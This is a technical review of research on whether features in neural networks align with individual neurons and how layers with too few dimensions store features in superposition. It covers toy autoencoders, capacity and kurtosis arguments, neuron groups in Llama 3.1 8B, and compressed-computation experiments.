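In networks with more hidden layers, the versions with isotropic activation functions, which have no special axes, also formed clusters. These clusters did not line up with the neurons, and Bird suggests that they reflect the task and the images.

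The two versions of tanh differ in output range as well as symmetry. The isotropic tanh limits the length of the whole output vector to 1, whereas an elementwise tanh with 18 neurons allows a length of up to √18, or about 4.2, so the difference in results might not be due to symmetry alone. Bird's experiments with leaky ReLU partly address this concern, because leaky ReLU has no such limit and still produced narrow beams only in its elementwise version.

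Bird judged the pictures by eye instead of computing a statistic. The method can also create a false impression of alignment, because the planes overlap along the coordinate axes and any chance cluster there appears several times. When Bird applied it to random Gaussian points, faint clusters appeared along axes that had no significance. The beams in the elementwise networks were much stronger, so the artefact probably doesn't explain them.

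Bird also compared how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed images they had not seen in training. In the table, "standardised" means that Bird rescaled each pixel to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the dataset.

| Activation function | Images | Lower reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| tanh | CIFAR, standardised | Isotropic in every comparison |
| tanh | MNIST, standardised | Isotropic in all but one comparison (32 neurons, three hidden blocks) |
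| tanh | CIFAR, not standardised | Mixed; elementwise was better with 32 neurons and two hidden blocks |
| Leaky ReLU | CIFAR, both versions | Isotropic in every comparison, by a large margin |

These networks are small, with at most 32 neurons in a layer, and all of them used the same learning rate, which may have suited one activation function better than the other. Preserving continuous detail is also especially useful for reconstruction. Still, the results help clarify how features gain from alignment. In a network with an elementwise function, an aligned code can have a lower loss than a rotated one, but this does not mean that the network does better than one with no special axes.

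### Specialised neurons without an activation function

Bird's experiments are good evidence that an elementwise activation function is enough to produce alignment, but they don't show whether it is necessary. In their 2025 conference abstract, *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, Robinson and Bonner report specialised neurons in layers whose outputs don't pass through an activation function.

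Robinson and Bonner used the activations of image models to predict one person's brain responses to photographs, as recorded by functional MRI. They fitted a linear regression, which gave each neuron a set of weights, and then repeated it with only the most heavily weighted neurons. They call a model's neurons specialised if a small fraction of them predicts the brain responses better than the same fraction of coordinates after a random rotation. Rotation makes no difference to the prediction when all coordinates are included.

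Some vision transformers showed strong specialisation. Their top neurons predicted the brain responses as well as the top principal components, which are the directions of greatest variation. The same transformer design had more specialised neurons when it was trained to match images with captions, or trained on images without labels, than when it was trained to classify labelled images.

This finding is compatible with Bird's, because a layer's axes can become special for more than one reason. The output of a vision transformer's layer is its residual stream, where Adam can make some coordinates stand out independently of any activation function. Robinson and Bonner mention an optimiser like Adam as a leading explanation but did not vary the optimiser. It probably can't explain the whole pattern, because researchers usually train vision transformers with a variant of Adam under all three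 methods. The methods also differ in training data and objective, either of which could contribute.

The measurement is also only indirectly related to interpretability. A coordinate could help to predict brain activity simply because it varies a lot, and the close match with principal components suggests that this may be part of the explanation. Such a coordinate need not correspond to a concept, so a layer can have specialised neurons in this sense and still show no advantage for its neurons in network dissection, as the networks without a final ReLU did. The size of the effect is uncertain too, because the brain data came from a single subject.

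### Neurons in language models

Experiments on small autoencoders can't show how closely neurons align with features in a large language model. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites an early test in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of a GPT-2 model. The explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. Some of the failures may reflect poor explanations, but a neuron with one simple meaning should be relatively easy to describe.

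Researchers have more recently tested which neurons cause a particular output. Arora and colleagues compared the MLP's hidden activations with its outputs in Llama 3.1 8B, a comparison that bears directly on the role of the activation function. For each, they looked for the smallest set of coordinates that preserves the model's behaviour on a subject-verb agreement test when every other coordinate of the same kind is fixed at its average value. This set was about 100 times smaller for the hidden activations than for the outputs.

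Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to the elementwise function, which acts on the hidden coordinates but not on the outputs. This is plausible, but the hidden layer is also 3.5 times as wide as the output, which could let each neuron be more specific. Rotating the hidden activations would be a cleaner test because it keeps the width the same.

They also traced how a chat-tuned version of the model answers questions such as what the capital of the state containing Dallas is. They found 257 neurons that influenced the answer to this question, selected 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activity altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, led the model to name the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single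 neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state. These results show that some individual neurons have a clear role, but the 23 neurons were chosen by hand, so they are not a fair sample of the 257.

The researchers in those experiments chose the task in advance. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly influence the same predictions. They recorded the most influential neurons in each layer for ten million prompts, linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance, and divided the resulting network into groups of at most 128 neurons.

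They then tested each group on new prompts. Removing the group had to change the model's prediction substantially. In the chosen layers, keeping only the group and a few neurons that are influential on a large share of prompts had to leave the prediction nearly unchanged. They also checked that those layers mattered for the prediction, because if they didn't, any group would pass the second test.

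One group of six neurons in six layers favours words beginning with a vowel after "an". The researchers measured changes in the prediction by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and increases as they become more different. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping them and four of the generally influential neurons, while removing the other 86,006 in those layers, gave a median of 0.053. Of the prompts on which the full group passed the tests, 99.7% ended in "an".

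This is strong evidence that the group has a specific function, but its members are partly interchangeable. Removing any one of the six neurons made almost no difference, so someone testing them one at a time might have concluded that none mattered. By contrast, removing one neuron from a group that copies names from earlier in the text raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Shilov and colleagues found a group that passed the tests in at least one layer for 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for randomly shuffled groups. The figure was 6.7% for groups of at most 16 neurons. It fell to 3.3% when a single group had to account for at least 12 layers. Of the groups they classified, most complete common phrases or suppress particular words, and only 3.7% retrieve information or perform calculations.

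A broader search might find higher percentages, because this one covered only the last token of each prompt and could have missed groups that were rare in its data. The percentages also describe only part of the computation, since a group that accounts for one layer does not explain the others. The method assigned every neuron to a single group at each level of detail, which makes it hard to detect neurons that serve several functions.

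A neuron can be used in several tasks without being polysemantic. Shilov and colleagues cite work by Feucht and colleagues, who identified 28 neurons that carry out addition in one layer of the same model. The model uses them for sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. Someone looking only at the text that activates these neurons might see several unrelated topics, although the neurons perform the same calculation in each.

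## How features share a layer with too few dimensions

When a layer has fewer dimensions than features, some features have to share dimensions or go unrepresented. This problem is easiest to study in a layer without neurons.

### A hidden layer without an activation function

The toy model that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022 compresses n feature values into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to recover the original values:

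h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

As before, column i of W is wᵢ, the direction of feature i. To reconstruct feature i, the model takes the dot product of the hidden vector with wᵢ, adds a learned bias bᵢ and applies a ReLU. This ReLU acts on the n outputs, one for each feature, not on the m hidden coordinates.

The training data are artificial, so the true features are known. Each xᵢ is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, independently of the others, so p is the feature density. The loss is the average over inputs of

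I₁(x₁ − x′₁)² + I₂(x₂ − x′₂)² + … + Iₙ(xₙ − x′ₙ)²,

where the importance Iᵢ stands for how much a real network's task depends on feature i.

Replacing W with RW, where R is a rotation, preserves the dot products in WᵀW, so every output stays the same. The hidden axes are therefore arbitrary, and any features that share dimensions do so because the layer has too few dimensions, not because of how the features line up with neurons.

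### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained the model with two hidden dimensions on five features of different importance. When every feature was always active, the model placed the two most important features at right angles and gave the other three no direction. For a feature without a direction, the best the model can do is set the bias to the feature's average value and output that every time.

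At a density of 0.2, the four most important features had directions. They formed two antipodal pairs at right angles to each other, with the two features in each pair pointing in exactly opposite directions. At a density of 0.1, all five features had directions, arranged as a regular pentagon.

A larger model with 20 features and five dimensions behaved similarly. As density fell, the less important features began to share dimensions first, and the most important ones kept their own dimensions the longest.

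### Why sparse features interfere cheaply

When a model has two equally important features and one hidden dimension, it can use the dimension for the first feature and always output the average of the second. The loss is then the variance of the second feature, p/3 − p²/4. Alternatively, it can store both as an antipodal pair, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1. The hidden value is then x₁ − x₂, and with zero biases the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

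If only the first feature is active, at 0.7, the outputs are 0.7 and 0, which is correct. If both are active, at 0.7 and 0.4, the outputs are 0.3 and 0, so each is too low by 0.4. The error in each output equals the smaller of the two values, which gives an average loss of p²/3.

The pair has a lower loss than dropping a feature whenever p is below 4/7. At a density of 0.01 its loss is about a hundredth as large, but when both features are always active it is four times as large. The pair does better at low densities because it adds loss only when both features are active, while a dropped feature adds loss every time it is active.

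The pair needs the ReLU. Without it, the pair would produce a false output of −0.7 for the second feature whenever the first was active at 0.7, so interference would occur as often as the features do. Shi and colleagues calculate that, for features that are either 0 or 1, the best linear readout of an antipodal pair explains only half of each feature's variance at any density. Elhage and colleagues trained a version of the model without the ReLU, and it never represented more features than it had dimensions.

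A pentagon also has positive interference, which the ReLU alone does not remove. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, with a dot product of 0.31, so one active feature at value 1 raises the readouts of both its neighbours by 0.31. As in a hidden neuron, a negative bias can remove this false signal, but it also distorts weaker true ones. With directions about 1.2 units long and a bias of −0.45, a feature active at 1 is recovered exactly and its neighbours read zero, but a feature active at 0.5 comes out as 0.28. This distortion offsets some of the benefit of representing a fifth feature. Both are proportional to p, so their ratio does not change as features become sparser. Any two of the pentagon's features also interfere when active together, but the resulting error shrinks in proportion to p².

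*Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) uses the same comparison to show that a layer without superposition is never optimal when features are independent and sparse enough. Suppose a layer gives m features their own dimensions and drops the rest. Adding one dropped feature in the direction opposite an existing one removes an error proportional to p and introduces one proportional to p². When p is small, the error removed is larger than the error introduced, so the loss falls.

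### Sudden changes of arrangement

The best arrangement can change abruptly. In the example of two features and one dimension, let the second feature have importance I, at most 1, while the first has importance 1. Storing both as a pair then beats dropping the second when

p < 4I / (2 + 5I).

For I = 0.1, this threshold is 0.16. In the better solution, the length of the second feature's direction jumps from 0 just above the threshold to 1 just below it. Elhage and colleagues call this a first-order phase change, by analogy with the freezing of water, because the loss curves of two different solutions cross. They trained ten models for each combination of density and importance and found similarly sharp boundaries.

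The original paper's calculated diagram compared only three solutions: keeping one feature, keeping the other, or storing both as a pair. Shi and colleagues point to a comment by Tom McGrath, published with that paper, which calculates the exact loss for the version without biases. McGrath found a fourth solution for dense features of similar importance, in which both features share the same direction and the model outputs their average for each.

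Pentagons can also change abruptly. Elhage and colleagues took five equally important features at a density of 0.05 and varied the density of one. As that feature became sparser, the other four spread towards it. Once it was about 2.5 times sparser than the rest, the best solution dropped it and arranged the other four as two antipodal pairs. Training often stopped at the worse of the two arrangements, so the researchers fitted each model several times and kept the best result.

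### How much of a dimension a feature has

Scherlis and colleagues measure sharing by a feature's capacity, the fraction of a dimension that it receives:

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / [(wᵢ · w₁)² + (wᵢ · w₂)² + … + (wᵢ · wₙ)²]

The denominator of a feature's capacity includes the feature's dot product with itself, so a feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1. Overlap with other features lowers it. A feature without a direction counts as having a capacity of 0. Each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 in an antipodal pair, 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3 among three directions at 120°, and 2/5 in a regular pentagon. Rotating W or scaling it by a constant leaves every capacity unchanged.

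The capacities in a layer add up to at most m. The proof uses the n × n matrix G = WᵀW, which contains all the dot products. Its columns lie in a subspace V with at most m dimensions, because W has only m rows. Cᵢ is the squared cosine of the angle between column i of G and eᵢ, the unit vector along the i-th axis of the n-dimensional space of features. This is at most the squared length of eᵢ's projection onto V, because no vector in V makes a smaller angle with eᵢ than that projection does. Over all n axes, these squared lengths add up to the dimension of V, which is at most m.

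The three directions at 120° reach the limit, since each has a capacity of 2/3 and the total is 2. Two unit vectors at 60° in a plane have a capacity of 0.8 each, so their total is only 1.6. Scherlis and colleagues prove that a layer reaches the limit only if its features split into groups at right angles to one another, with the directions in each group spread evenly over that group's subspace.

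This grouping appears clearly in models that Elhage and colleagues trained with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions at many densities. Feature capacities clustered at 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 2/5 and 3/8, the values for antipodal pairs, triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons and square antiprisms (two parallel squares, one turned by 45°). For example, five features in three dimensions formed a triangle and an antipodal pair at right angles to it, using 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3 dimensions. Features in different groups don't interfere with each other, so each feature has fewer sources of interference. Elhage and colleagues suspect that such neat shapes are partly specific to the toy model, which seems likely because features in real networks differ in importance and density.

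### Where the next bit of capacity goes

Scherlis and colleagues treat training as dividing a fixed amount of capacity among features, so giving more to one means taking it from others. The marginal value of capacity for a feature is how much the loss falls per unit of extra capacity. If two features each have part of a dimension but different marginal values, moving a little capacity to the one with the higher value lowers the loss. At the best allocation, all partly represented features therefore have the same marginal value, λ.

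A feature receives no capacity if the first small amount would reduce the loss by less than λ per unit of capacity. It receives a full dimension if the last small amount still reduces the loss by more than λ per unit. This argument requires only that extra capacity never increases the loss and that, for every allocation within the limits, some matrix W produces it.

Whether features share dimensions depends on how the marginal value of capacity changes as a feature gets more of it. With diminishing returns, the first half of a dimension is worth more to a feature than the second half, so it makes sense to divide dimensions between features. With increasing returns, a feature gains more from extra capacity the more it has, so the best allocation gives some features a whole dimension and others none.

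### The kurtosis threshold

Scherlis and colleagues calculate the returns exactly for a simpler task, in which the target is a single number, y = v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + … + vₙxₙ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The model squares its m hidden coordinates, adds them up and adds a constant. The sum of the squares is the squared length of the hidden vector Wx, so here too, rotating the hidden layer doesn't change the output, even though squaring is an elementwise activation function.

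The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Their kurtosis κ is then the average of xᵢ⁴. The earlier test for outliers measured kurtosis across the coordinates of one activation vector, but here it describes how one feature's value varies across inputs. Writing qᵢ for the squared length of wᵢ, and choosing the best constant, the average squared error is

(κ − 1) Σ (qᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²,

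where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different features. The first term penalises representing a feature too weakly or too strongly. It grows with κ because the error it measures depends on xᵢ⁴. The second term is interference, which depends on xᵢ²xⱼ². For independent features of variance 1, the average of xᵢ²xⱼ² is 1 at any density. Raising the kurtosis therefore makes interference cheap in comparison with neglecting a feature.

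By the definition of capacity, the squared dot products of feature i with all the others add up to qᵢ²(1/Cᵢ − 1). The loss is therefore a sum of separate terms, one for each feature. Choosing the best length for each direction gives

marginal value of capacity = 2 [ (κ − 1)vᵢ / ((κ − 3)Cᵢ + 2) ]².

Capacity appears only in the denominator, multiplied by κ − 3. If κ is greater than 3, the denominator grows with capacity, so returns diminish and features may share dimensions. If κ is less than 3, returns increase and each feature gets either a whole dimension or none. If κ is exactly 3, the kurtosis of a Gaussian, the marginal value does not depend on capacity, so for equally important features all ways of dividing the full budget are equally good.

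Sparsity raises kurtosis. If a feature is active with probability p and its active values have mean 0 and kurtosis K, its overall kurtosis is K/p. For active values spread uniformly around zero, K is 9/5, so the overall kurtosis exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6. For Gaussian active values, K is 3, so any sparsity raises the overall kurtosis above 3. The condition for sharing in this model is therefore heavy tails, which sparsity is one way to produce.

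### Six features in three dimensions

In an example with six features, three dimensions and a kurtosis of 10 (a density of 0.18 if active values are uniformly distributed), the marginal value is 2[9vᵢ/(7Cᵢ + 2)]². Partly represented features must therefore have equal values of 9vᵢ/(7Cᵢ + 2).

If all six features have importance 1, they share the three dimensions equally, with 3/6 = 0.5 each. As the first feature's importance v₁ increases, it gains capacity and the other five lose capacity equally, until the first has a full dimension and the others split the remaining two, with 0.4 each. At that point, the quantity is 9/(7 × 0.4 + 2) = 1.875 for each of the five and 9v₁/(7 + 2) = v₁ for the first. The first feature therefore gets a full dimension only once its importance reaches 1.875 times that of the others.

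| Importance of the first feature | Capacity of the first feature | Capacity of each other feature |
|---|---|---|
| 10/31 (about 0.32) or less | 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 1.875 or more | 1 | 0.40 |

At a kurtosis of 3 or less, the middle rows disappear. The first feature gets a whole dimension if its importance is slightly above 1 and nothing if it is slightly below. As kurtosis rises, the importance needed for a whole dimension approaches 2.5, and the importance below which the model ignores the feature approaches zero.

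These numbers don't apply to other models. Scherlis and colleagues also trained their model with ReLU and GELU in place of squaring, and found the same general pattern of abrupt changes at low kurtosis and gradual ones at high kurtosis. But in the ReLU-output model of Elhage and colleagues, also with six features in three dimensions, a feature could remain in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others. Capacity in that model also stayed close to 1/2 across a wide range of conditions, because antipodal pairs work so well in it.

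The grouping of features also differs, which could matter for interpretability. A layer made of antipodal pairs can be rotated so that each coordinate represents only two features. The quadratic model puts all partly represented features into one large group, so some coordinates mix many features however the layer is rotated.

### How many features can be active at once

In theoretical work from 2026, Guo and colleagues studied much larger layers, training the ReLU-output model on 10,000 equally important features with an average of 50 active at a time. In narrow layers, some features had directions of substantial length and the rest had lengths near zero, even though all the features were statistically identical. These layers still represented more features than they had dimensions. Widening the layer steadily increased the share of represented features until every feature had a direction.

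Their explanation again compares two costs. Leaving a feature out costs the same at any width. Representing it exposes its readout to interference from the other active features, with a variance of roughly s/m times their mean squared value, where s is the average number of active features. The two costs become comparable at a width of about

m* ∼ s log(n/s).

With n = 10,000 features and s = 50 of them active, s log(n/s) is about 265, though the formula leaves out a constant factor. When the layer's width m is well below this value, the loss is roughly proportional to s and depends only weakly on m. When m is well above it, the loss is roughly proportional to s²/m, so doubling the width roughly halves the loss.

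Unlike the jumps in the small models, this transition is continuous, with the fraction of represented features rising smoothly to 1. The formulas assume independent features and approximate interference as Gaussian noise, and they match the trained models well. When some features were more frequent than others, representing all of them required a wider layer, but the loss was lower because frequent features received more space.

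Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, prove bounds without such an approximation, but for a model that has no bias and applies an odd power such as t³ to its outputs instead of a ReLU. They measure how much the model reduces the squared error compared with always outputting zero. Without superposition, the reduction is at most proportional to pm. With t³, the best reduction is proportional to pm³ when there are more than m³ independent features and the density is below 1/m³. Up to constant factors, ten dimensions can then represent about a thousand features instead of ten.

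They construct the weights in their proof algebraically and doubt that training would find them. For denser features, their upper and lower bounds no longer match, so the best possible loss is unknown.

One of their bounds holds even if the features do not occur independently. If the distribution of active values is symmetric around zero and reasonably close to Gaussian, the layer can reduce the error by at most a constant times m. The total error to be removed is proportional to pn, the average number of active features. A layer therefore cannot recover most of its features' variation if many more than m are active at a time, however many features there are in total.

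In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible result for the simpler goal of identifying which features are active when each is either 0 or 1. They prove that ReLU(WᵀWx + b) can do this with high probability when about m/log n features are active, if the features are independent and their directions are spread evenly with small overlaps. If the readout must work for every combination of active features, the limit falls to about √m.

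One example places 50 features in 25 dimensions so that any two directions have a dot product of 1/7 or −1/7. If three features are active, an inactive feature's readout is at most 3/7 and an active feature's is at least 1 − 2/7 = 5/7, so a threshold between these values always separates them. With four active features, both limits equal 4/7, and some combinations fail. Yet in one plotted input, a threshold of 6/7 correctly identifies all six active features. Positive and negative interference usually cancel to a large extent, so the limit on active features that guarantees separation for every combination is far stricter than typical inputs require.

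### Features that occur together

The capacity formula and its limit of m depend only on the directions in W, so they hold for any data. The kurtosis threshold requires independent features, because its derivation sets the average of xᵢ²xⱼ² to 1.

If two features are never active together, this average is 0 and interference between them adds nothing to the loss. In the quadratic model, six mutually exclusive features could share a single dimension with no error. If two features are always active together, but with independent values, the average is 1/p. At a density of 0.1 that is 10, while the kurtosis for uniform active values is 18. Making such features sparser increases the loss from interference as fast as the loss from neglect, so sparsity no longer favours sharing.

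Elhage and colleagues saw similar effects when they trained the ReLU-output model, with two hidden dimensions, on two pairs of features. The model placed the features in a pair at right angles if they were always active together, and in opposite directions if they never were. An image classifier might therefore give fur, ears and eyes separate directions but use the same dimension for fur and windows.

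With three pairs of features that occur together, two dimensions don't have room for all the right angles. At densities below about 0.05, the six features formed a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side. As density rose, the pairs merged one after another, and the model kept only the sum of the two features in each merged pair. A researcher looking for two separate features in such a layer would find one direction that represents both.

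Another of their models had 20 features in 10 dimensions. The features formed two sets of ten, and those in the same set were all active on the same inputs. The directions within each set were almost exactly at right angles, and nearly all the overlap was between the sets. Someone who studied this model only on inputs that activate one set would see almost no superposition, although the layer represents twice as many features as it has dimensions.

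## What happens when the shared dimensions are neurons

When a layer has an activation function but fewer neurons than features, each feature benefits from having its own neuron, but some must share neurons or go unrepresented. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how sparse the features are. When features do share neurons, the neuron axes still influence how they share them.

### Ten features and five neurons

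Elhage and colleagues combined the two effects by adding a ReLU to the hidden layer of their toy model:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

A general rotation of W now changes the outputs, so each entry of W can be read directly as the weight from one feature to one neuron. The model had ten features and five neurons, and each feature was 0.75 times as important as the one before. Models this small were hard to train well, so the researchers trained 1,000 for each result and kept the one with the lowest loss.

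| Feature density | Neurons with one feature | Neurons that share | Features they share |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.5 or more | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| About 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.04 or less | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Two neurons can distinguish three features with a binary code. In a simplified version, the features have weights (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) to the two neurons. When one feature is active at value 1, the neurons output (1, 1) for the first feature, (1, 0) for the second and (0, 1) for the third. Reading these outputs with the same weights gives the first feature a score of 2 when it is active and 1 when either of the others is, so a bias of −1 corrects the scores to 1 and 0. The other two features need no bias. The code fails when the second and third features are both active at 1, because their weights cancel and both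 neurons output 0.

At a density of 0.12, one of the four sharing neurons seems to separate three important features from three less important ones. Each important feature also uses two of the other three neurons, and each less important feature uses one of them. At densities of 0.04 and below, each of the ten features corresponds to a different one of the ten pairs that five neurons can form.

The axes therefore still matter in superposition. Without an activation function, five features in a plane form a pentagon that one can rotate to any angle. Here, features line up with small sets of neurons. But each neuron belongs to four of the ten pairs, so it responds to four features, and one has to look at two neurons to tell which is active.

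Because this model only has to reproduce its input, larger versions escape the hidden ReLU by keeping their neurons in the linear range.

### Absolute values with 40 neurons

Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a second network to output the absolute value of each feature, which it cannot do without the hidden ReLU. It had 100 features, 40 neurons and separate input and output weights. Active features took values between −1 and 1, and each feature was 0.8 times as important as the one before.

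Computing an absolute value exactly takes two ReLU neurons, so the layer could handle only 20 features without sharing neurons. The other 80 features account for only about 1% of the total importance, so sharing would help this network little unless features are sparse.

At densities of 1 and 0.3, every neuron was monosemantic. A few became slightly polysemantic at 0.1. At 0.03, a small number were highly polysemantic and represented features of low importance. More neurons became highly polysemantic as density fell further, and at 0.001 all 40 were. The researchers judged this by eye from plots of the weights.

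Between these extremes, the layer contained both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. The most important features tended to have monosemantic neurons, much as important features had their own dimensions in the model without neurons. Elhage and colleagues see a similar mixture in real networks. In InceptionV1, for example, polysemantic neurons are more common in later layers, where a feature such as a floppy ear is presumably rarer than the simple edges that early layers detect. This fits the toy model, but polysemantic neurons can also have other causes.

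### One strong feature and several weak ones

Many neurons in the absolute-value network had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. Such a neuron can look monosemantic if one examines only its strongest activations.

Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 for feature A and 0.2 for each of features B, C and D. Each feature is active on 1% of inputs, with a value between 0 and 1. Without A, the neuron's activation can't exceed 0.6, so A is active whenever the activation is above 0.6. But A is inactive on about three quarters of the inputs that activate the neuron.

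Elhage and colleagues point out that the strongest activations of many language-model neurons have an obvious common theme, while the weaker ones are a mixture.

### Unequal weights and inhibition

A network may depend on weak activations that are easy to dismiss as noise. Elhage and colleagues worked out how two features shared a neuron in an absolute-value network with only a little superposition.

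The simplest way for two features to share a neuron would be for it to compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and add the result to both outputs. This handles the positive side of feature 1 and the negative side of feature 2. When x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the first output is correctly 1, but the second is also 1 when it should be 0. When x₁ is 0 and x₂ is −1, the first output is 1 when it should be 0.

The trained network used unequal weights instead. With the paper's example weights, the neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂), and the network adds half of this value to the first output and twice the value to the second.

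| Active feature | Neuron's activation | Added to output 1 | Added to output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 2 | 1 (correct) | 4 (should be 0) |
| x₂ = −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 (should be 0) | 1 (correct) |

Feature 2 now barely disturbs the first output, but feature 1 disturbs the second output much more than before. Another neuron removes this error by inhibiting the second output. Suppose it computes ReLU(x₁) and the network subtracts five times that value from the second output. When only feature 1 is active, at value 1, the second output receives 4 − 5 = −1, which the final ReLU turns into 0. When only feature 2 is active, the inhibiting neuron outputs 0 and the second output stays correct.

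The arrangement fails when both features are active. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1, the shared neuron's activation is 2.5, so the second output receives 5 − 5 = 0 when it should be 1. Inhibition is still worthwhile for sparse features, because without it the squared error would be 16 every time feature 1 was active alone at value 1. The network instead misses a value of at most 1, and only on the rare inputs where both features are active.

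The shared neuron reaches 2 for feature 1 and only 0.5 for feature 2, but it still supplies the whole correct output for feature 2 because the large output weight makes up for the weak activation. Judged by its activations alone, it looks like a detector of feature 1 with some noise, so working out what a neuron does requires looking at its output weights as well as the inputs that activate it.

### A network that seemed to compute 100 functions

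A fifth of the absolute-value network's features carry nearly all the importance, so it is not a clean test of how many functions a layer can compute. In 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced a model of "compressed computation" in which all features count equally. It has 50 ReLU neurons and must compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features, whose values lie between −1 and 1.

A naive solution computes 50 of these functions exactly and ignores the rest. The average of ReLU(x)² over values between −1 and 1 is 1/6, so ignoring half the features gives a loss of 1/12, or about 0.083, after dividing by the feature density. Braun and colleagues' network had a lower loss, which they took as evidence that it computed more functions than it had neurons.

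Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to an unintended part of the task. The network represents the features as random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and a residual connection adds the input to the neurons' contribution. Because the directions are not exactly at right angles, this connection delivers x − Mx instead of x, where the matrix M comes from the small overlaps. The target is x + ReLU(x), so the neurons have to supply

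ReLU(x) + Mx.

A small example with two features and one neuron shows how the extra term can help. Only one feature is active at a time, with a value of 1 or −1. If M is zero, a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁) and ignores x₂ has a total squared error of 1 over the four possible inputs. A shared neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and adds half the result to each output has the same total error, so sharing doesn't reduce the error.

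Now suppose M adds 0.3 times each feature to the other's target. The targets for the two positive inputs become (1, 0.3) and (0.3, 1), which are more similar than before. A shared neuron that adds 0.65 of its activation to both outputs now has a total error of 0.67, below the old baseline of 1, even though it does not distinguish the two features.

Bhagat and colleagues found that the real network's advantage disappeared when they set M to zero. A network trained with M also returned to the naive loss as soon as they continued its training without M. With random matrices, the advantage grew with the standard deviation of M's entries until this reached about 0.03. These results are strong evidence that the low loss came from the mixing term. The mechanism is only partly clear, because a solution they built by hand from M beat the naive loss but did not match the trained network. Shi and colleagues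 add that these curves come from single runs without error bars.

The disputed network also responded to all 100 features about equally, at around 70% of full strength. Responding equally to all features is therefore not enough to show that a network computes in superposition.

### Squared errors and fourth-power errors

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, so that the target was exactly ReLU(x), and changed the loss to L^4. Each feature was active on 2% of inputs. Heimersheim had also worked on the earlier critique.

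With the usual squared error, the network learned half of the 100 features and ignored the rest. When the loss was the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well. Every other exponent tested above 2, from 2.5 to 8, also spread the error evenly.

Higher powers penalise large errors more heavily. An error of 1 adds as much to the loss as 100 errors of 0.1 under squared error, and as much as 10,000 of them under the fourth power. A network can then lower its loss by replacing complete misses with many small false signals.

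Squared error gives no such incentive when only one feature is active. Setting each feature to 1 in turn and recording all the outputs gives a 100 × 100 matrix, which would ideally be the identity. The outputs are a linear readout of 50 neurons, with no added constants, so this matrix has rank at most 50. Any such matrix differs from the identity by a total squared error of at least 50, and the naive solution achieves this minimum.

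The toy model without an output ReLU had the same limitation and never used superposition. The absolute-value network has an output ReLU that removes false signals, which probably explains why it learned to share neurons under squared error.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out most of how their network operates. Each feature has a "codeword", a set of five to seven neurons that it activates, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The output weights nearly match a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, the standard matrix for undoing a linear map as far as possible. To test the codewords, they placed the activations that one feature produced on another feature's neurons. The second feature then had the largest output for every pair they tested.

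Codewords overlap, so an active feature also raises the outputs of inactive ones. The network limits this by scaling down its outputs, so an active feature comes out at about 81% of its true value. A simplified network with the same codewords, but with all its weights set by just three numbers, had 1.13 times the trained network's loss. The naive solution had about 28 times the loss, but this loss uses the fourth power of the error, which heavily penalizes ignoring features.

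This is good evidence that the network computes approximate versions of all 100 functions with shared neurons. It also shows that the choice of loss can determine whether superposition appears. The paper does not test which of the two losses is closer to the pressure on neurons in a language model.

A second group, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), confirmed the effect of the loss in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, a study of 400 small networks with 50 to 400 neurons and features that were either on or off. They calculated the largest number of features that could be active at once with linear threshold rules still able to identify every feature from the neurons' inputs. In networks with twice as many features as neurons, this limit was at most one after training with squared error, but with fourth-power error it was about four for 50 neurons and ten for 400.

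Untrained networks with random weights reached about three and eight, which means much of this capacity requires no learning. On the underlying continuous measure, the advantage of training fell from 42% at 50 neurons to 18% at 400. These limits describe the worst case, but typical combinations of features may be easier to identify.

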